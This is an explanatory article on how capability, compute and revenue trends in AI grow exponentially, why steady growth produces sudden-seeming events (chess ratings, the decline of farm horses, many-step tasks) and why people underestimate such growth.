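# How people perceive and plan around exponential trends in AI capability and investment

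## What is growing exponentially in AI

Several quantities in artificial intelligence have grown roughly exponentially for years, meaning that they multiply by about the same factor in each equal period of time. They include the computing power (compute) that companies use to train and run their models, the revenue they earn from those models, and the length of the tasks that the models can complete. Exponential growth looks regular on a chart with a logarithmic scale, but people who live through it often describe long quiet stretches followed by sudden change.

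Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described this contrast in a June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said that he had watched a "smooth exponential" for his whole career, and that the experience of it was "nothing's happening, nothing's happening, nothing's happening, a little things happen, and then zoom". He had followed the line on the graph and concluded that Anthropic would probably lead the AI companies in revenue and valuation around the time of the interview. When it did, he was surprised only by the details.

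### Doubling times and growth factors

The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. The growth factor is the multiple by which it grows in a year, and it equals 2^(12/d), where d is the doubling time in months. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. One that doubles every 4 months doubles three times a year, so it grows by a factor of 8. Growth by a factor of 10 a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

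A difference of a few months in doubling time matters more than it seems to. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 35-fold, while one that doubles every 4 months grows 512-fold.

Each doubling also adds more than all the earlier doublings together. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles six times, to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the last doubling adds 32, while the first five add 31 in total. Anthropic's revenue is a real example. The news site Kahawatungu, in *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), put it at $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $5.0 billion for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. Including the first quarter of 2026, about $4.7 billion by subtraction, the earlier total is still only $9.7 billion.

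### Why the curve has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee", though people often speak of one as the point where the curve stops crawling and starts to climb. On a chart ten centimetres high that shows a quantity growing from 1 to 1,024 in ten doublings, the line has risen about three millimetres after five doublings. After seven it has risen just over a centimetre, and most readers would place the bend near there. If the quantity doubles ten more times and the chart is redrawn at the same height, the whole of the first curve lies within a tenth of a millimetre of the bottom, and the bend seems to come around the seventeenth doubling.

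In both drawings, the line reaches an eighth of its full height three doublings before the right-hand edge, so the position of the apparent knee depends on where the chart stops. If a quantity doubles every 4 months, three doublings take a year. Whenever someone draws such a chart, growth will therefore seem to have taken off about a year earlier.

A log scale removes the illusion by showing exponential growth as a straight line. Equal distances on the scale represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. The slope of the line is the growth rate. If that rate changes, the line bends, and the bend stays at the same date however far the chart extends. Whether the AI trends have bent in this way is a separate dispute.

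### What the time horizon measures

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled human needs for them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

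A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The human times come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less work than an employee who knows the project does in a working day.

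METR's researchers introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). At that time, OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before METR revised it in November 2026.

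METR had to revise its task suite because the models had become too capable for it to measure reliably. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities kept improving exponentially while performance on work that needs judgment lagged; for example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

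The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not affect the doubling time, whereas one that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias of the second kind, that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

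Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

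### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, so that it can compare models too far apart in ability for any one test. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the statistics behind Epoch's companion index for mathematics. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, then rescales the results so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes the index comparable with the ECI.

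In a model of this kind, each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by a fixed factor. Suppose five points double the odds on some question. An AI model that gets it right half the time has odds of 1 to 1. Gaining five points raises the odds to 2 to 1 (a 67% chance of success), ten points to 4 to 1 (80%), and fifteen points to 8 to 1 (89%). The odds therefore grow exponentially when the score rises linearly.

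Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The ECI measures performance on benchmarks, and a model with a high score can still fall well short of doing useful work.

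Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's own version and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can check little of this, and METR stated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

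### Revenue and compute

Anthropic's revenue is now the best-documented financial series, because the company filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives yearly revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025, so revenue grew about 9-fold and then about 12-fold. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,300% higher than in the same months of 2025, or 14 times as large.

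Companies and journalists more often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate at the end of a year far exceeds its revenue for that year. Early in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and from $1 billion to $9–10 billion in 2025. These round figures fit the filed accounts only as run rates at the start and end of each year. Smooth tenfold growth from a run rate of $100 million to one of $1 billion would bring in about $390 million over 2024, and Anthropic filed $386 million. The same calculation for 2025 gives at most $3.9 billion, but Anthropic filed $4.59 billion, so growth that year probably came earlier than a smooth curve implies.

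Extrapolating from short periods requires more caution. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which compounds to about 80 times over four quarters, and that this pace would not continue. Second-quarter revenue was about 2.4 times that of the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that growth slowed in the third quarter and guessed that it was picking up again in the fourth. Anthropic left the run rate blank in the filing and warned that its growth "may not be sustainable".

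Figures for compute are less precise. Amodei told Bloomberg that a company like his might have three or four times as much compute in a year, but declined to give an exact figure. That would mean compute doubles every six to seven and a half months. Kahawatungu counts roughly $637 billion in Anthropic's named contracts for future compute, and Mowshowitz puts all its commitments at about $800 billion. Demand inside the laboratories is also rising. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

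### The latest figures side by side

The table adds one figure, the 80% time horizon, from Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Pace | Shape in its own units | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, 80% success | 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) | doubles about every 4 months | exponential | measured by METR; Naam, Newsroom America |
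| ECI | 166 (GPT-6 Astra; two later models now lead) | about 14 points a year | straight line | measured by Epoch; Lee |
| Anthropic revenue | $11.56 billion in Q2 2026, a run rate of about $46 billion | 14 times in a year (first half) | exponential so far | self-reported in a regulatory filing; Kahawatungu, Nolan |
| Anthropic compute | undisclosed | 3 to 4 times in a year | exponential if the pace holds | self-reported, a rough remark by Amodei |
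| Coding-agent use, median OpenAI researcher | $2,400 a day, October 2026 | up 62% in a month | too short a series to tell | self-reported; OpenAI |

The ECI and the time horizon describe much the same progress in different units. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the pace on METR's own chart. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the rule comes from the models on that chart. Since a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to repeated doublings of the time horizon, one commentator can call progress steady and another can call it explosive while both read the data correctly.

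Naam himself doubts that either unit applies to real work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, based on data the two companies have released about their own staff's use of AI.

Success rates cannot grow exponentially indefinitely, because they cannot pass 100%. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate doubled, and it can double only once more. The odds of success, which have no upper limit, rose nearly threefold for these tasks and about 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours, where the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may reflect a change in the tasks, since researchers could give the agents different work as the models improved.

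## How steady growth produces sudden events

Steady growth produces a sudden event when an outcome depends on the growing quantity passing a fixed threshold. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, argued this in his December 2025 essay *Horses*. He wrote that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, with no noticeable effect on horses for most of that time. Then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for forty years, yet a grandmaster who won 90% of games against them in 2000 lost 90% ten years later.

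Jones's third example was his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later the number of questions had fallen by 80%. There are no public data on those questions, but there are records of chess ratings and horses.

### Overtaking a fixed rival

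Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The table applies this formula to a program that gains 50 points every year on a human whose rating stays the same.

| Years before or after parity | Program's rating minus the human's | Program's expected score |
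|---|---|---|
| 20 before | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15 before | −750 | 1.3% |
| 10 before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 before | −250 | 19% |
| parity | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 after | +500 | 95% |

The program gains 50 rating points every year, and each year's gain multiplies its odds by 1.33. Yet its score rises by only 5 percentage points over the first ten years in the table, compared with 62 percentage points over the ten years around parity. A grandmaster who judged the program by its results would have seen little reason to worry during the first decade.

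Jones's ten-year figure is too short for the growth rate he gives. Dropping from a 90% score to a 10% score takes a swing of about 763 rating points, from 382 ahead to 382 behind, which would take 15 years at 50 points a year. A grandmaster who scored 90% in 2000 would still have scored 34% in 2010.

The actual ratings come closer to his ten years, because progress was not perfectly steady. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. Its list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, gives 3558 for the best program in July 2020 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), an average gain of about 53 points a year. The top program passed the best human in 2006, when Rybka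 1.2 was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov 2851. By the formula, Kasparov could still have expected to score 43% against it.

By September 2008 the leading program was rated 3238, which would have cut Kasparov's expected score against it to 10%. The last 336 points took a little over two years, but would have taken almost seven at 50 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports a 2008 jump equal to four years of normal progress, which came partly from new hardware in the tests. If the average pace since 1984 gives a fair estimate of program ratings in 2000, the expected score of a player of Kasparov's strength fell from about 90% to 10% in roughly nine years. The comparison is rough because most of a program's rating comes from games against other programs.

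The same arithmetic applies to any success rate that depends on ability in this way. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which is 6.3 doublings. When a chess rating rises by 50 points a year, the odds double every 2.4 years. At their recent pace, OpenAI's agents would take about two and a half years to go from 10% to 90% on research tasks of two to four hours, if the tasks stayed comparable.

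### What happened to the horses

The census supports Jones on the direction of the change in horse numbers but not on its speed. The figures below come from USDA's *Horses and Mules*, which covers animals on farms.

| Year | Horses and mules, millions | Loss since the previous row, millions | Loss in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | | |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 6.3 | 25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 26% |
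| 1950 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 45% |
| 1959 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 61% |

The number fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%. It fell by nearly 90% over the longer period from 1920 to 1959. Jones's figure of 25 million horses in 1920 also includes mules. Time magazine gave 21.5 million for horses alone, already 1.5 million fewer than in 1910.

Farms lost between 4.7 and 6.3 million animals in each of these periods, so the decline was nearly linear. It accelerated only in percentage terms, because similar losses came out of a shrinking total. The yearly counts in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) show no collapse either. The largest yearly loss after 1940 was 979,000 animals, in 1947, and farms never lost more than 13% of their remaining animals in any year up to 1958.

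Each farm changed abruptly when it sold its last team of horses or mules, but the country as a whole took forty years. Farms had different thresholds for switching to tractors. Csorba cites a study from the South in which a tractor cut operating expenses per acre by up to half for certain operations. But a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford one unless he also did paid work for others. In 1954, 17% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. The number of tractors grew gradually, from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026), doubling every eight years on average.

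The number of horses and mules grew almost sixfold between 1840 and 1920, while steam power was spreading. A growing technology can raise demand for something it will later compete with, as long as the two do different work, so the rising number of horses did not show that they were safe from replacement.

How long such a transition lasts depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how fast the technology improves. Suppose one farm needs an engine twice as good as another farm does. At 20% a decade, engines take 38 years to improve that much, whereas a technology that doubles in performance every four months takes only four months. This calculation supports Jones's fear that people will get less time than horses did better than the horse numbers do. It assumes that users are waiting for better performance. If a contract, a regulation or the cost of reorganizing an office is holding them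 back, faster improvement shortens the wait by less.

Jones's colleagues faced almost no such obstacles to switching to Claude. Jones says Claude was soon answering 30,000 questions a month, more than seven times as many as he and his colleagues had answered. Most of those must have been questions that nobody had bothered a colleague with before. People asked more questions because answers were easier to get, but they did not ask Jones more.

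### Tasks made of many steps

Even without any rival, a model can also go from nearly always failing a task to completing it fairly reliably, if the task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. Suppose the model makes an error on each step with probability e and never repairs one. Its probability of completing a task of n steps is (1 − e)^n. The table shows this probability as the error rate repeatedly halves.

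| Errors per step | Success on a 100-step task | Number of steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 17 |
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

Each halving raises the chance of success to about its square root, which greatly increases a small probability but barely changes one near 100%. The right-hand column doubles each time. A researcher who plots the length of task that a model can complete therefore sees steady exponential growth, while a manager with one 100-step task sees the model fail almost every time and then, three halvings later, succeed more often than not.

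Amodei used this reasoning in an April 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, reproduced in *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. Klein had asked what AI models still lacked to do a junior software engineer's work or plan a child's birthday party. Amodei answered that such jobs easily take 20 or 30 linked actions, so each action has to be about 99.9% accurate. Over 30 steps, 90% accuracy per step gives a 4% chance of success, 99% gives 74%, and 99.9% gives 97%. He guessed that reaching that level would take one to four more generations of models.

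The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard and all errors are independent, which is not true of real models. GPT-5, for example, got the same result in all six attempts on about two thirds of METR's tasks near its time horizon. If failures were purely random, a task that the model completes half the time would give six identical results only about once in 32 cases. Much of the failure must therefore come from particular steps that the model could not do. Lowering the general error rate does not help with such a step, and the model will keep failing tasks that contain it until it learns that step, perhaps all at once.

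Models can also catch their own mistakes. Fixing half its errors helps a model as much as making half as many, so better checking can raise its success rate on long tasks even if the individual steps get no more accurate.

### Looking only now and then

The longer people wait between checks on a growing trend, the larger the change they see. If a quantity doubles every four months, someone who checks monthly sees it rise by 19% each time. Someone who checks yearly sees it multiply by 8, and someone who returns after two years finds it 64 times as large.

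The effect is strongest for people who try a model on a task of their own, find that it fails, and try again much later. Suppose the task has 100 steps, the model has a 4% chance of error at each step, and that error rate halves every four months. The chance of success is 1.7% on the first attempt and 61% a year later. The user, who saw none of the intermediate stages, would reasonably report that the model could not do the job last year and now it can.

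Even close observers see new models only when companies release them. In 2024 Amodei expected a new generation every four to eight months. If capability doubles every four months, each release brings a two- to fourfold gain after months of no visible change. Releases from several companies partly fill the gaps, so the best available model improves in smaller steps than any one company's models do. Developers can test unfinished models between releases, which may be one reason Amodei describes progress as smooth while others experience it as a series of shocks.

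Researchers have to correct for this when they look for jumps. In one version of its data, Epoch AI draws a straight line between successive record-setting models instead of holding the score flat until the next release. Otherwise, more frequent releases could look like faster progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the time since the last observation. If a record stays the same for a hundred years and then rises by what the earlier trend predicted for that century, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity.

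### When the public notices

Public attention follows technical progress even less closely. Amodei told Klein that progress comes from an "underlying process that is smooth" but "looks very spiky" to the public. His example began with GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018 with roughly 1/100,000 of the computing power used for 2024 models. He and his colleagues found that performance improved steadily with larger models and more data, and they expected a model to have great economic value if someone spent $100 million or more on it instead of $10,000.

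GPT-3 followed in 2020, and several companies trained better models in 2021 and 2022, but few people outside the field paid attention. Amodei began to wonder whether he had been right about the technology but wrong about its practical value. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by his account three years' worth of excitement came all at once.

ChatGPT was more capable than GPT-3 and was also offered as a chatbot, which GPT-3 had not been. The date of the surge therefore depended partly on a product decision, which no one could have predicted from a chart of model performance. Amodei similarly called the technology "eerily" predictable but the public's response very hard to predict, much like guessing which musician will become popular. He nevertheless thought further surges were likely to come from models that converse more naturally and models that carry out tasks on a user's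 computer.

This is the recollection of one man whose company gains if people believe in the smooth curve, and he offered no measure of public attention. In his account, attention came after the capability, but in computer chess it came before. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 in front of sold-out audiences of about five hundred, and the public remembers the match as the moment machines overtook people. The top program's rating on the Swedish list didn't pass the best human rating until nine years later. A surge of interest is therefore poor evidence that a capability has just crossed a threshold.

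### The dispute over emergent abilities

In all these cases the underlying quantity grows steadily and only the outcome jumps. Researchers have argued about whether language models also made real jumps as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, started the dispute in 2022 with a survey of dozens of examples. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then improved sharply.

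In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the apparent jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each of five digits right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that looked emergent did so under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in simple image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

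Later work partly supports both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, and this pattern remained even when answers received partial credit. The same year Charlie Snell and colleagues found that small models begin to succeed at a task earlier if they are given extra training on it. They used this to predict where models without the extra training would start to succeed, in the best cases from models trained with a quarter of the compute. So harsh scoring explains many of the original examples but not all, and researchers can sometimes predict a real threshold.

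Schaeffer's objection is about what researchers can predict, and the jumps still matter to users. An accountant can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for her. The sudden improvement she sees is real, even though a finer measure would have revealed it in advance.

### Real jumps in the history of technology

A discontinuity is a real departure from the earlier trend. AI Impacts spent several years collecting examples for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, found data for some, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate,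 so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to lie plainly outside it. Of 38 trends in about 21 areas, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons.

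These proportions overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, about two thirds of the trends had no large, robust jump. The results also depend on which curve the researchers treated as normal. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend whose growth rate was rising.

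Some of the jumps came when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. AI Impacts explains the transatlantic flight of 1919 this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not yet fly the 1,600 miles needed. By the time they could, sixteen years of improvement had made them about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

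The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, repeated the pattern. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone who followed the speed of rockets could have forecast the jump. Following the power of explosives would not have helped anyone forecast nuclear weapons in the same way. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

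A standard that counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress does not suit fast-moving fields. AI Impacts found no such jump in computer chess, but ten years of progress there is about 500 rating points, enough to raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 95%. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon did on average from 2019 to early 2025, a ten-year jump would be about a 145,000-fold gain. AI could make many jumps that matter a great deal to users without any of them meeting this standard.

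### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are the best candidate for a recent discontinuity in AI. Epoch AI looked for one in four measures of capability, including its own index and METR's 50% time horizon. In three of them, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast.

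When a new method causes both a one-time jump and faster growth, the faster growth matters more in the long run. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every eight months, and a new method doubles it at once and shortens the doubling time to four months. After a year, the jump accounts for a factor of 2 and the faster growth for a factor of 2.8. After three years, the jump still accounts for a factor of 2, but the faster growth accounts for a factor of about 23.

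In AI Impacts' collection, the growth rate of 15 trends changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. AI Impacts describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a surprising new result should raise expectations about the results that follow. But a single point above the trend line cannot show whether the slope has changed. AI Impacts adopted a new, faster trend only after two surprising results in a row.

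Epoch could not isolate the cause of the acceleration. Over the same few months, developers also let models use more computing power to answer each question and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check and reward answers automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration.

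## Why people underestimate exponential growth

People usually underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition, even if they know the starting value and the growth rate. Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias. People with this bias miscalculate the growth, whereas thresholds and infrequent checking can make steady growth look sudden even to people who calculate it correctly.

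Nathan Meikle, a business professor who studies how people judge AI, illustrates the bias with a choice between a billion dollars and the money from doubling a penny 64 times. His employer, the University of Kansas, puts the doubled penny at more than $184 billion in its press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024). The true figure is about $184 quadrillion. The penny passes a billion dollars at the 37th doubling and reaches $176 billion at the 44th, so the published figure is about 20 doublings too low. Somebody probably mixed up the units, and the error is easy to miss because people can't tell by intuition that the result is a million times too small.

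### The pollution index

Research on the bias goes back to *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975). Participants saw an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and were asked to estimate its value five years later. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of them estimated less than half the correct value and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

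*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) identifies three critical flaws in this much-cited experiment, including an error in the answer key. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave the right answer as 25,000, which is 13.5% too high. Their series follows the powers of e (about 2.718), and the tenth power of e is 22,026. A participant who answered 12,000 would therefore have been counted as guessing less than half the correct answer, when the guess was more than half. The conclusion has still held up better than the study. A 13.5% error cannot explain why two-thirds of the guesses fell below a tenth of the answer, and later experiments with other questions found the same bias.

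Wagenaar and Timmers then varied how the growth was presented. Giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). In 1979 they replaced the pollution index with duckweed spreading over a pond, and people underestimated its growth too.

People also make this error about growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated the number of known coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

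### Formulas for the error

Researchers have proposed several formulas for what a biased forecaster expects. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out the main ones. Suppose a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate ρ in each period, so that its true value after t periods is κ(1 + ρ)^t. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff describe the forecast as a weighted average of exponential and linear growth:

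forecast = α · κ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − α) · κ(1 + ρt)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct when α is 1, while a forecaster with an α of 0 adds the same amount in every period, like a saver who forgets that interest earns interest.

If an epidemic starts with 974 cases and grows by 26% a day for 30 days, a forecaster who treats the growth as fully linear adds 26% of 974, or about 253 cases, every day.

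| α | Forecast after 30 days | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,571 | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 256,242 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 503,912 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 751,583 | 75% |
| 1 | 999,253 | 100% |

The linear part contributes so little here that α is nearly the same as the fraction of the right answer that the forecaster gives.

Wagenaar and Sagaria's own formula instead assumes that people think in multiples but apply too small a growth rate. It replaces the exponent t with βt, where β is between 0 and 1. Wagenaar and Timmers report that β was typically below 0.2 in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments. With β at 0.2, a person expects the pollution index to grow by 22% a year instead of 172%, and so to reach about 400 instead of 22,026.

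The two formulas lead to different long-run errors. A forecaster with an α of one eighth ends up three doublings behind reality and stays there, so his forecasts are late by about the same amount of time. A forecaster with a β of one half falls further behind as growth continues. He is five doublings behind after ten doublings and ten behind after twenty.

In *Perception of inflation* (1984), Gregory Jones argued for a third description, polynomial growth. In the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, each step adds more than the last, but the multiples shrink from 4 to 2.25, 1.8 and 1.6. Someone who extrapolates this way notices the acceleration but still expects percentage growth to fall. Jones found that a polynomial fitted another researcher's data better than Wagenaar's type of formula did. Schonger and Sele point out that models like these are meant only to predict people's answers,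 not to describe how people think.

### Asking for a date instead of a number

The wording of the question changes the size of the bias considerably. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested this on 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's schools and non-essential shops were closed. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, paid all participants the same fee and asked them not to use calculators.

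All the students read about the epidemic in the example above, which started with 974 cases. Half were told that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other half that cases doubled every 3 days, which is the same rate. Countermeasures would slow the growth to 9% a day, or a doubling every 8 days. Within each half, some students estimated numbers of cases and others estimated lengths of time.

| Question (right answer) | Median answer, told the growth rate | Median answer, told the doubling time |
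|---|---|---|
| How many cases in 30 days? (about 1 million) | 15,000 (90% too low) | 256,000 (67% too low) |
| How long until 1 million cases? (30 days) | 30 days (42% too long) | 30 days (21% too long) |
| How many cases would the measures avoid in 30 days? (about 985,000) | 8,600 (94% too low) | 82,000 (87% too low) |
| How much time would the measures gain? (about 50 days) | 60 days (44% too short) | 50 days (36% too short) |

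In Levy and Tasoff's terms, stating the doubling time raised the median student's α from under 1% to about 25%, probably because a doubling time breaks the problem into steps that a person can count. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and many people know or can work out that ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand. Compounding thirty daily increases of 26% is much harder to do mentally.

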